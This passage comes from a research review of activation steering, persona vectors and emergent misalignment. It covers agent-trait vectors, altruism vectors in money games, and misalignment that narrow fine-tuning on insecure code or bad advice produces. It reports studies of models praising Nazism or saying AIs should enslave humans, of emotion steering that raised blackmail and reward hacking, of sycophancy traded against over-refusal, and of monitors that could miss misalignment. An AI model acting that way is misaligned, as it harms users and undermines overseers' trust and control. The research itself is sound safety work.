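| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector made the agent ask less, and none had its largest effect on the measure of its own trait. The persistence vector even reduced the number of turns. Yet the vectors were almost perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.086. Yap's explanation is that agents like this one have a single main disposition, to act or to defer to the user, and that steering in several unrelated directions can shift it.

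These measures cannot support that strong a claim. A run counts as autonomous if it contains no question, even if the agent does nothing, so the agent scored as perfectly autonomous at α = 5. The persistence and risk vectors have the highest autonomy scores in the table, seemingly in part for this reason, since Yap reports that they suppressed questions without redirecting the agent to other actions. Their score of 1.29 is exactly what would result if 27 of the 50 unsteered runs and all 50 steered runs contained no question. Their rows are also nearly identical, although the vectors come from different traits and layers, as we would expect if both had mainly disrupted the agent's habit of asking questions.

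The risk measure also depends on the number of questions, because it is a share of all calls. When there are fewer questions, the calls that run code automatically make up a larger share.

Yap did not steer with random vectors, which matters because the pushes were large. Yap reports that the strongest usable push, for tool use, was 12.8 times the RMS norm of the activations. If "RMS norm" means the typical size of a single entry, the push was about 0.28 times the length of a whole activation. In Gilg and colleagues' experiments with Gemma, a push of 0.10 times that length was enough to make nearly all open-ended replies incoherent. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that one of three random directions partly suppressed a model's refusals when the push was longer than the activation.

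Disturbance is a poor explanation for the effects of the other three vectors. The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors all significantly increased the number of other tool calls, and a merely confused agent would be unlikely to run more code or searches. The three vectors also led to different actions. In the best setting for each vector, searches made up 88% of all calls with the tool-use vector, 63% with the deference vector and 44% with the autonomy vector.

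Oddly, adding a deference vector made the agent ask the user fewer questions, perhaps because of how deference was defined. Yap's prompts treated it as following instructions literally, avoiding challenges and holding back suggestions, and an agent with those habits might well carry out the task without asking. The measure counts questions, so it may be scoring a different trait from the one the probe learned.

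Other studies provide better evidence for a narrower shared variable, namely whether to call a tool at all. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) computed a mean difference between prompts on which a model was likely to call a tool and prompts on which it was unlikely to. In Qwen3 4B, changing α from −2 to 3 raised the call rate from near zero to 79–100%, depending on the tool. The same method worked in four other models, including two mixture-of-experts models.

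The direction also made the model less likely to call six tools that were not used to compute it, including email and a database. For five of the six, it lowered the likelihood of a call more than a direction computed for that tool alone. It hardly affected which tool the model chose. With steering at α = 2, the model still used the search engine for all its calls on factual questions and the calculator for 99% of its calls on arithmetic.

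Gong and colleagues took their direction from coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss". They applied it unchanged at decision points in τ²-Bench, a set of long agent tasks with many tools. Adding it led Qwen3 8B to call a tool on 70% of the turns where it would have written text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. Random vectors of the same length changed 0.0% and 1.5% of these decisions. This is one of the few cases where a direction from a narrow task also works in realistic agent use, although the experiment changed one decision at a time and did not follow its consequences through a whole task.

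But in Yap's setup a question to the user is also a tool call, so calling a tool doesn't always mean acting independently. The autonomy vector mostly replaced questions with actions. It only slightly lowered the share of runs without any tool call, from 38% to 30% at α = 2. The opposite change may also be possible. In an example from *RealControlBench* (2026), unsteered Qwen3 8B looked up a company's shares although the user hadn't said which company. With a "clarification" vector, it asked first.

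There is good evidence for a general tool-calling direction and some evidence that several vectors can make an agent ask less. It remains unclear whether persistence, risk and deference are parts of one disposition, because Yap's measures could hardly have distinguished them. The 23 behavioural axes of *AgentHabit* (2026) would be a fairer test. *AgentHabit* gives an agent an instruction aimed at one axis and measures how much its behaviour changes on the other 22, and the same could be done with vectors.

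### Two equally accurate probes

Yap's second main finding compares the vectors for risk calibration and tool use, which come from the same autoencoder at layer 21. On new pairs of prompts, the risk probe explained 79.5% of the variance in the labels and the tool-use probe explained 79.2%. The vectors were about equally long, and the cosine between the probes was −0.017. According to Yap, the tool-use vector increased tool calls other than questions at its best setting (d = 0.39), while the risk vector never did (d = 0.00 at best). Yap infers that the risk direction correlates with bold or cautious behaviour but does not help cause it.

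The design is unusually well matched, so neither the layer, the probe's accuracy nor the vector's length can explain the difference. The outcome is less clear than Yap suggests. The comparison uses the number of tool calls, which is what the tool-use vector targets. On the risk measure, the two vectors did about equally well (d = 0.40 for the risk vector and 0.45 for the tool-use vector), though neither result would remain significant after correction for the 35 steered conditions.

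One discrepancy is that the table above gives the risk vector an effect of 0.26 on other tool calls at α = 2, not zero. The tool-use vector's effect is 0.62. With 50 runs in each condition, these estimates have standard errors of about 0.2. The tool-use vector probably steers tool calls better, but the data don't show that it is the only one that works. The failure to steer facts and medical answers is stronger evidence that a probe can be accurate without being able to steer the model.

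Risk-taking has been steered in another experiment. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B choose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of n tokens or nothing. They trained a probe on examples of risk-taking, and steering along its direction shifted the model's choices by a controllable amount. Gambling is a much simpler trait than Yap's risk calibration, which combined trying new approaches, going beyond the task and tolerating uncertainty. A probe could predict the labels for that mixture from whichever part was easiest to detect, which might have little to do with running code.

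### Altruism vectors in money games

Yap recorded only the agent's actions, but Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, also recorded the reasons it gave for them. They instructed Qwen2.5 7B to be altruistic or self-interested when answering 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping colleagues, then built persona vectors from the answers. They added the altruism vector at layer 20 while the model played six one-round games and explained its choices. The vector comes from free text and is tested on a narrow task, the reverse of most experiments on transfer.

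In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to a player who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a steering coefficient of 3. Steering also raised its offers in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, and in an "Apology Game", where the model had earlier cost the other player $100.

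The reasons changed as well. The table shows how often certain words appeared in an average answer.

| Word | Coefficient −3 | Unsteered | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "utility" (Dictator Game) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| "payoff" (Apology Game) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| "kind" | 0 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

Subtracting the vector had a much weaker effect on choices. The model became slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, but its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rose again at more negative coefficients. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. Part of the asymmetry arises simply because a model that gives away $15 can give at most $15 less but up to $85 more. The rise at strong negative steering may just be a result of disrupting the model, since its answers also became less coherent there and Sun and Zhang did not test random vectors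 for comparison.

Negative steering works well when the unsteered model shows more of the trait, which leaves more to reduce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, which gave away 46.4% of its money without steering. They had it play the Dictator Game as a generous or a selfish person and built a vector from the autoencoder features that differed between the two roles. Adding this vector moved the model toward an equal split, and subtracting it moved the model toward giving nothing.

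The same vector also changed the model's behavior in other games. In the Trust Game, the model sends money that triples on the way, and the other player decides how much to return. The model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. Answers to three numerical trick questions hardly changed, so the vector doesn't simply raise every number the model writes.

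Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, explain Sun and Zhang's asymmetry differently. They propose that models have an active process that favours cooperation, and that steering can amplify this process more easily than reverse it. Their own results don't fit this explanation very well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, they set the position of Llama 3 8B's activation along one direction. Depending on the position, the probability of cooperating fell from 0.393 to as low as 0 or rose to as high as 0.925.

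Their work also raises a problem with using such games to measure a disposition. Three larger models cooperated in every round when the options were named Cooperate and Defect, but cooperation fell to 36–52% when the researchers renamed them Circle and Square. The models had responded largely to a word, much as some multiple-choice vectors track an answer letter. Sun and Zhang's result for the Prisoner's Dilemma may have the same weakness, but amounts of money don't depend on a label in this way.

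It's also unclear how well persona vectors control such choices in larger models. In *Social Priors* (2026), steering Qwen3 32B along a direction assembled from ready-made role and trait vectors changed the amount of money it transferred by at most $0.09. At another layer, no persona direction changed the amount by more than $0.24, although versions of the model trained to be prosocial and antisocial differed by $1.66. None of these directions was built specifically for altruism, so this is only an indirect challenge to the results from the 7-billion-parameter model.

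### Sounding forgiving while acting less so

In Sun and Zhang's experiments, a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each answer for the intended trait on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings did not always match the choices. In the Apology Game, raising the altruism coefficient from 0 to 5 tripled the rating but increased the payment by only 50%.

For forgiveness, the ratings and the model's decisions sometimes moved in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang built the forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in eight situations, most of which involved a player who had behaved badly. Adding the vector raised the forgiveness rating in every game, but the model's decisions became less forgiving in the Trust Game, in a choice between partners and in a game about punishment. In the punishment game, the other player has taken $15 too much from a shared pool, and the model can pay $5 to make that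 player lose $15. Stronger steering toward forgiveness made the model punish more.

The written answers partly explain this. In the Trust Game, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent around $30 as a cautious sign of trust. The unsteered model was more likely to express sympathy for the other player's difficulties and to stress how much it could gain by investing. The judge preferred the steered model's language of reconciliation, even though that model sent less money.

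Most of the evidence that vectors change personas in free text comes from ratings like these. They can show that a model sounds more agreeable, impolite or anxious, but not that it will make matching decisions when it has money to spend or tools to use. This gap also appears with prompting. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), instructions to adopt a persona strongly changed how models described themselves but did not consistently change what they did. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar split with steering directions for risk.

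A judge given both the decision and the explanation may also fail to separate them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the altruism rating rose mainly because the model cooperated more often, but elsewhere it could rise because of the wording alone. It would be better to record the decision separately and have the judge rate the explanation with the decision removed.

Choices are also ambiguous, because they depend on beliefs as well as dispositions. A person can forgive someone who kept all the money last time and still expect them to keep most of it this time. Sun and Zhang made separate vectors for expectations, using answers that assumed other people would be generous or selfish, forgiving or resentful. They then reversed the roles, so the model predicted how much the other player would give or whether that player would forgive.

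The expectation vectors changed these predictions more, and more often in the intended direction, than the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness did. The model therefore seems to represent its own conduct at least partly separately from other people's. Sun and Zhang did not steer expectations while the model made its own choices. If raising its expectations of the other player led it to send more than $30, that would suggest its caution was due more to low expectations than to a lack of forgiveness.

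## Narrow fine-tuning and the directions behind broad misalignment

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a small set of new examples. It can alter the model's behavior in all kinds of conversation even when every example comes from one narrow task. When this broad change is harmful, researchers call it emergent misalignment. They have traced much of it to directions in the activations, which they can add to an ordinary model or remove from a misaligned one. This is the best evidence so far that something learned in a narrow domain can change a model's whole persona.

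### From insecure code to harmful advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. But it also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some of these answers it praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave them about 50% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

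These rates depend heavily on the questions and the model. GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, had a rate of about 5% on the eight questions.

Betley and colleagues compared the misaligned model with three others. They had trained one on secure code, one to comply with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code but with prompts that asked for it, for example for teaching. None of the three became misaligned in a similar way, so the researchers suggest that the model learns from the intent that the answers in its training data seem to reveal. Nadaf's results don't support this in Qwen2.5 14B, which gave harmful answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on ordinary insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the teaching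 version.

Bad advice has a larger effect than bad code in open models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent, compared with 67% in earlier work. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, which has only been through pretraining, so it doesn't depend on a chat model's safety training.

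But the new persona appears more in some contexts than in others. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave more harmful answers when Betley and colleagues asked it to write them inside a Python template, a format closer to its training data.

### What a rank-one adapter adds

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W and trains a small addition to them. In the simplest case the addition has rank one, and a layer that used to compute Wx from its input x now computes

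W′x = Wx + (a·x)b,

where a and b are trained vectors. The number a·x sets how strongly the adapter responds to the input, and b is the fixed direction that it adds. If a·x is about the same for every token, the adapter does exactly what steering along b would do, a point that Beckmann and Butlin (2026) make in *Where is the Mind?*. If a·x is large only in medical text, the adapter changes medical answers and leaves other conversations alone.

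In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues used this property to study a version of Qwen2.5 14B that they had fine-tuned with rank-one adapters. They found that some adapters were narrow and acted only in the context of the training data, while others were general and contributed to misalignment on unrelated questions. One round of fine-tuning can therefore produce both narrow and general changes in a model's behavior.

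Soligo and colleagues also computed a misalignment direction, the mean difference between the fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding it to the original model produced misalignment. Removing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned model and in two other fine-tuned versions of the same original.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested a more distant transfer in Qwen2.5 32B by adding a direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave harmful answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a separate test, removing a misaligned model's own direction cut its rate of harmful answers from 21% to 10%. The direction clearly has a causal role, but its effect in the second model was small, and removing it left about half of the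 misalignment.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of broad misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Yap later used for agent traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations for pretraining text, yielding 2.1 million features.

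They then measured how much fine-tuning raised each feature's average activation on 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10% of replies incoherent.

The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, and in chats to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a character to play. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The subtraction result is stronger evidence, because the ten features were chosen from 1,000 for their effect when added, so adding them was certain to do something. Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm, satire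 or fiction.

The toxic persona feature can also be used to detect misalignment. The increase in its activation after fine-tuning separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, whereas harmful answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. So the same feature both detects and controls misalignment here, unlike in the experiments on hallucination. However, it classifies whole models, not single replies.

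Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misalignment.

The features vary in the persona they produce. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while the sarcasm and satire feature did cause factual errors. The fine-tuned models also differed in which features had become more active. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more active sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers, and the insecure-code model differed most from the rest. So a single misalignment score can fail to distinguish between different changes in character.

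### Why training would find the general solution

Wang and colleagues attribute the breadth of the change to pretraining. The pretraining text included many villains and bad advisers, so the model could already imitate them. Moving toward such a character makes insecure code more likely in every training example, which lowers the loss. Learning to write bad code while staying helpful elsewhere would require a more specific change. In 2026, Soligo and colleagues argued similarly that broad misalignment has a lower loss than narrow misalignment, so training reaches it more easily.

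If this is right, a fine-tuning method with more capacity should be better at learning the narrow task alone. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks. A higher rank allows a more complicated change to the weights.

| Rank of the adapter | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | Measured rate of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
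| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Broad misalignment decreased as adapter rank increased, while the narrow skill improved unevenly. Models trained with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, gave harmful answers 0.34% of the time in four further training runs, compared with 3.41% for models with rank-32 adapters. The adapters' weight changes also pointed along the misalignment direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning.

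This supports the explanation, but only under particular conditions. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the broad effect was at most about 2% at every rank. Each rank in the table comes from a single training run. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced about 22% harmful answers, so capacity alone doesn't keep what the model learns narrow. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the model can isolate what it learns only if the training data also produces activations far from those of ordinary questions, as code does.

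The training losses only partly fit the explanation. Every rank-64 adapter reached a lower loss than every rank-1 adapter, as we would expect if the narrow solution is better once the model has enough capacity for it. But full fine-tuning ended with a higher loss than the adapters and was the narrowest of all. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports on 29 learning schedules for one model and one subject, none of which achieved better alignment without also raising the training loss. That result suggests that better alignment is hard to separate from higher training loss, but it doesn't explain why.

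More direct support comes from inoculation, a method in which researchers add a line to the training prompts that makes the bad answers unsurprising. A helpful assistant following such a prompt would also write insecure code, so training on that code gives the model no reason to adopt a villainous persona. When Drake and Eberstadt did this, the rate of harmful answers fell from 4.75% to zero.

Nadaf tested two further predictions in Qwen2.5 14B. The first was that, if the general solution is easy to find, the first step of training should already lead toward it. In 69% of the prompt groups, the first step on insecure code did favour harmful answers more than the first step on the teaching version of the same code. But the difference was only about 7% of an effect that both versions shared, and a first step on harmless chat favoured harmful answers even more. The second prediction was that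 the loss should be unusually flat along the persona directions, so that training could move along them without raising the loss much. Instead, the loss curved about seven times as sharply along them as along random directions. The persona may still be the quickest way to learn the task, but a flat loss does not explain why.

### Persona vectors as gates

Beckmann and Butlin are philosophers who ask which part of a language model would count as a mind, if any part did. They argue more broadly that persona vectors act as gates, each giving access to a large set of computations that the weights already contain.

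1. Fine-tuning on one narrow task changes a model's answers about medicine, politics and whom to invite to dinner.
2. A few thousand examples of bad code can't have taught the model how to give harmful answers on all those subjects. The computations behind those answers must already have been in the weights.
3. Fine-tuning moves the activations along a persona vector, and steering along the same vector can produce or suppress the behaviour without any change to the weights.
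4. The position along the vector therefore determines which of the existing computations the model uses.

The argument also implies that steering near the end of the network should do little, because a gate has to be set before the computations it selects. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that persona steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones.

The first premise is secure, and the second is plausible because chat models can write convincing villains when asked. The third is only partly true. Adding the direction can produce broad misalignment, but in Drake and Eberstadt's test, about half of the misalignment remained after the direction was removed. Either the removal was incomplete or other mechanisms produce the same behaviour.

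The premises also don't establish that the vector selects among separate computations. It could change behaviour everywhere if the same computations ran for every persona and the vector only changed their inputs. Beckmann and Butlin themselves say that personas might share most of their machinery. The evidence from layers doesn't settle the question, because the multiple-choice vectors of Panickssery and colleagues also worked best in the middle of the network, as should any direction that later layers have to turn into words. A better test would be to steer the model on many subjects and record whether different components become active for each subject.

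Beckmann and Butlin also cite the preference direction of Gilg and colleagues as a sign that the gating reaches deep. They rely on the direction's reversal for harmful tasks under the evil persona, but that reversal appeared only in Gemma.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that narrow fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 chat prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. On a broader set of prompts, models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern, with correlations from −0.66 to +0.69. The −0.73 average somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged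 the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model.

Even so, the finding rules out a persona that fine-tuning switches on equally in every conversation. In the formula for a rank-one adapter, a·x depends on the input, so an adapter may push hard along the persona vector on prompts like its training data and only weakly on others. An instruction to be evil, by contrast, is in the prompt whatever the user asks. The finding is still compatible with a gate, because the gating argument concerns what happens after the adapter's push.

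### Do misaligned models share one direction?

If fine-tuned models shared a single misalignment direction, a developer could monitor it in all of them. Soligo and colleagues found that directions from models trained on different bad advice mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another. To look for shared components as well, Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B separately on the medical, financial and sports data. They then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models.

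Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, so the heads contribute to misalignment and not just to fluent text. But the test used only nine questions, and all three datasets consist of advice in the same conversational format.

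Li and colleagues compared a wider range of data, and the similarity largely disappeared. They also rewrote some of the datasets as code while keeping the content.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
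| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The most informative comparison is between medical advice and its code version, which have the same content but whose directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.46. Part of each direction must therefore depend on the format of the training data. This would happen if, for example, models trained on code also tended to answer ordinary questions in code.

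Low cosines still leave room for a shared cause. Suppose two directions of equal length are v₁ = s + d₁ and v₂ = s + d₂, where s is a shared part and the other parts are perpendicular to it and to each other. Then

cos(v₁, v₂) = ‖s‖² / ‖v₁‖²,

so a cosine of 0.18 means that the shared part makes up 18% of the squared length. A part that small can matter a great deal, as the letter component in Gao and colleagues' experiments did.

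Removing a direction is a more direct test. Olmo fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. When Li and colleagues removed that model's own direction, the rate fell to 1.30%, but when they instead removed a direction found in the insecure-code model, it rose to 15.28%. They didn't test a random direction for comparison, so the rise could come from disturbing the model rather than from that particular direction. Still, the result shows that removing a direction found in one misaligned model can fail to reduce misalignment in another.

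Behaviour varies in a similar way. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour showed very different mixes of the eight kinds. Such findings can be fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length between the datasets.

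The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Models trained on similar kinds of bad advice seem to share a direction. Models trained on advice and models trained on code may share only a component of their directions, such as the toxic persona feature, which became more active in GPT-4o after both kinds of training. A monitor tuned to the full direction from one dataset could easily miss misalignment from another.

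### Directions from an unmodified model

Although the training in these experiments is narrow, most of the directions do not come from a narrow source. Soligo and colleagues computed their direction from misaligned and aligned answers in a fine-tuned model, so its broad effect on the original model is much less surprising than the same effect from a probe for insecure code would be. Wang and colleagues come closer to a narrow source. When they ranked 2.1 million features by how much each one's activation rose on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But this ranking also required a fine-tuned model to compare with the original.

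Nadaf found a related structure in Qwen2.5 14B before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. Nadaf did this for four subjects, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference for each. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

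Adding this shared structure to the unmodified model raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4% as the strength increased, with at least 98% of answers coherent. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The model that Nadaf fine-tuned on bad advice gave misaligned answers only 27.7% of the time. Removing the structure from the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely, but it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. Removing it after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

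So the directions behind emergent misalignment exist, at least in part, before the fine-tuning that reveals them. But Nadaf found them by contrasting two characters, much as researchers do when they compute persona vectors, and not by fitting a probe to a narrow task. Fine-tuning can make any change to the weights that lowers the loss, including a change of persona, whereas a probe for insecure code might only detect a particular function name.

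Fine-tuning can also affect the persona indirectly. When Nadaf prevented the trained weight matrices from changing along the shared structure, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without that constraint. The weight change can therefore activate the persona directions without pointing along them, so fine-tuning works quite differently from adding a fixed vector. To test whether a narrow direction can also activate them, researchers could compute the mean difference in activations between secure and insecure code in an unmodified model, steer ordinary conversations with it, and compare the results with those from random directions and from a model fine-tuned on the same code.

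## Emotion and role directions in larger chat models

Nadaf computed directions from descriptions of reckless and careful speakers. Two larger projects in 2026 also took their directions from characters. One steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, with directions computed from short stories about emotions. The other had open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play hundreds of roles, and found that the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's usual Assistant. In both projects, steering changed behaviour in situations very different from the text that supplied the directions. But that text was free writing on many subjects, so neither project tests whether a direction computed from a forced choice would do the same.

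### Emotion vectors from short stories

*Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) began with a list of 171 emotion words. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), which later repeated the procedure in an open model, describes it step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for each pairing of an emotion with one of 100 topics, 205,200 in total. Each story had to depict the emotion without naming it.

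The researchers then ran the model on the stories and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion is usually clear. The vector for emotion e is

v_e = h̄_e − h̄,

where h̄_e is the average over that emotion's stories and h̄ is the average over all 171 emotions. The vector for calm is therefore the difference between calm and an average emotion, and not between calm and a neutral state.

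To remove features unrelated to emotion, they also ran the model on neutral dialogues. They found the main axes of variation p₁, …, p_K that together explained half of the variance there, and removed the part of each vector that lay along them:

v_e′ = v_e − Σ (v_e·p_k) p_k.

This cleaning step can determine whether a vector passes a control. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), steering along a direction for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) had less effect than the strongest random direction before cleaning and more effect after it.

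Sofroniew and colleagues validated the vectors by checking which passages in other texts activated them most and by comparing the vectors' arrangement with human ratings of emotions. The main axis among the vectors explained about 27% of their variance, and positions along it correlated at 0.81 with ratings of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is). The next axis explained about 14% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how calm or worked up an emotion is).

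An orderly arrangement doesn't show that the model uses the vectors. Hollowell found nearly the same arrangement in Gemma 2 27B before any chat training, with correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. The valence correlation was already 0.48 in Gemma's fixed token vectors, before the first layer, so much of the structure could reflect the words in the stories.

The passages are better evidence, but only when read as a whole. Hollowell found that the most strongly activating passages usually suited the emotion. But for 52.6% of the vectors, the single highest token was uninformative (a digit, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the"), compared with 66% for random directions. When the emotion's own name appeared in a top document, activation peaked on it in only 9 of 148 cases, so a monitor that flags single tokens would often point to the wrong place.

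### From fictional characters to the model's own conduct

According to the summary in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), steering changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences. It also made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to reward hack, which means gaming a test instead of doing the task it is supposed to measure.

This is far from the source stories, which describe invented people and are meant to convey a feeling, not to show an AI cheating on a test. The multiple-choice vectors of Panickssery and colleagues, by contrast, came from questions about the behaviour they were meant to change. An emotion vector that raises the rate of blackmail must affect something the stories and the test scenario share.

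The stories behind each vector may still have a type of character in common. A story about a frightened or desperate person often includes what fear or desperation drives people to do, so the vector could represent a tendency to act like such a person as well as the feeling. Wang and colleagues explained emergent misalignment in a similar way. To separate the feeling from the tendency, researchers could compute vectors from stories in which the characters feel an emotion but never act on it.

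Steering toward one emotion also tends to move others. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering toward sadness also raised ratings of anger and lowered ratings of happiness. Opposite emotions are also not equally easy to produce. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) steered a model along a line between joy and anger. Three raters who did not know which texts were steered agreed that the tone shifted as intended each time, but the joyful text stayed fluent while the angry text became garbled profanity.

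### Less sycophancy, more refusals

The most detailed figures on emotion and behavior come from smaller open models. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed mean-difference vectors for 27 emotions from labelled texts and had each model rate the emotion words for valence and arousal. They then fitted two perpendicular directions that reproduced the ratings, and added one or the other at every layer and token.

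The arousal direction controlled both refusal and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B. The sycophancy tests were multiple-choice questions in which the user states an opinion.

| Llama 3.1 8B, steering along arousal | α = −0.30 | Unsteered | α = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 93.5% | 86.5% | 59.5% |
| Agrees with the user about politics | 61% | 78% | 84% |

Nine random directions had almost no effect. Lowering arousal therefore makes the model less sycophantic, but also makes it refuse more requests, including ones it should answer. At α = −0.45, refusals on XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, rose from 8% to 86%. The 86% figure probably overstates the problem, because between 29% and 71% of the text steered along arousal at that strength was abnormal, compared with less than 2% at strengths up to 0.20.

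Sun and colleagues summarise the pattern as compliance. A model with higher arousal is more likely to agree with opinions and to carry out harmful requests than one with lower arousal. A developer who wants a model that disagrees with users but still helps them would need a different steering direction.

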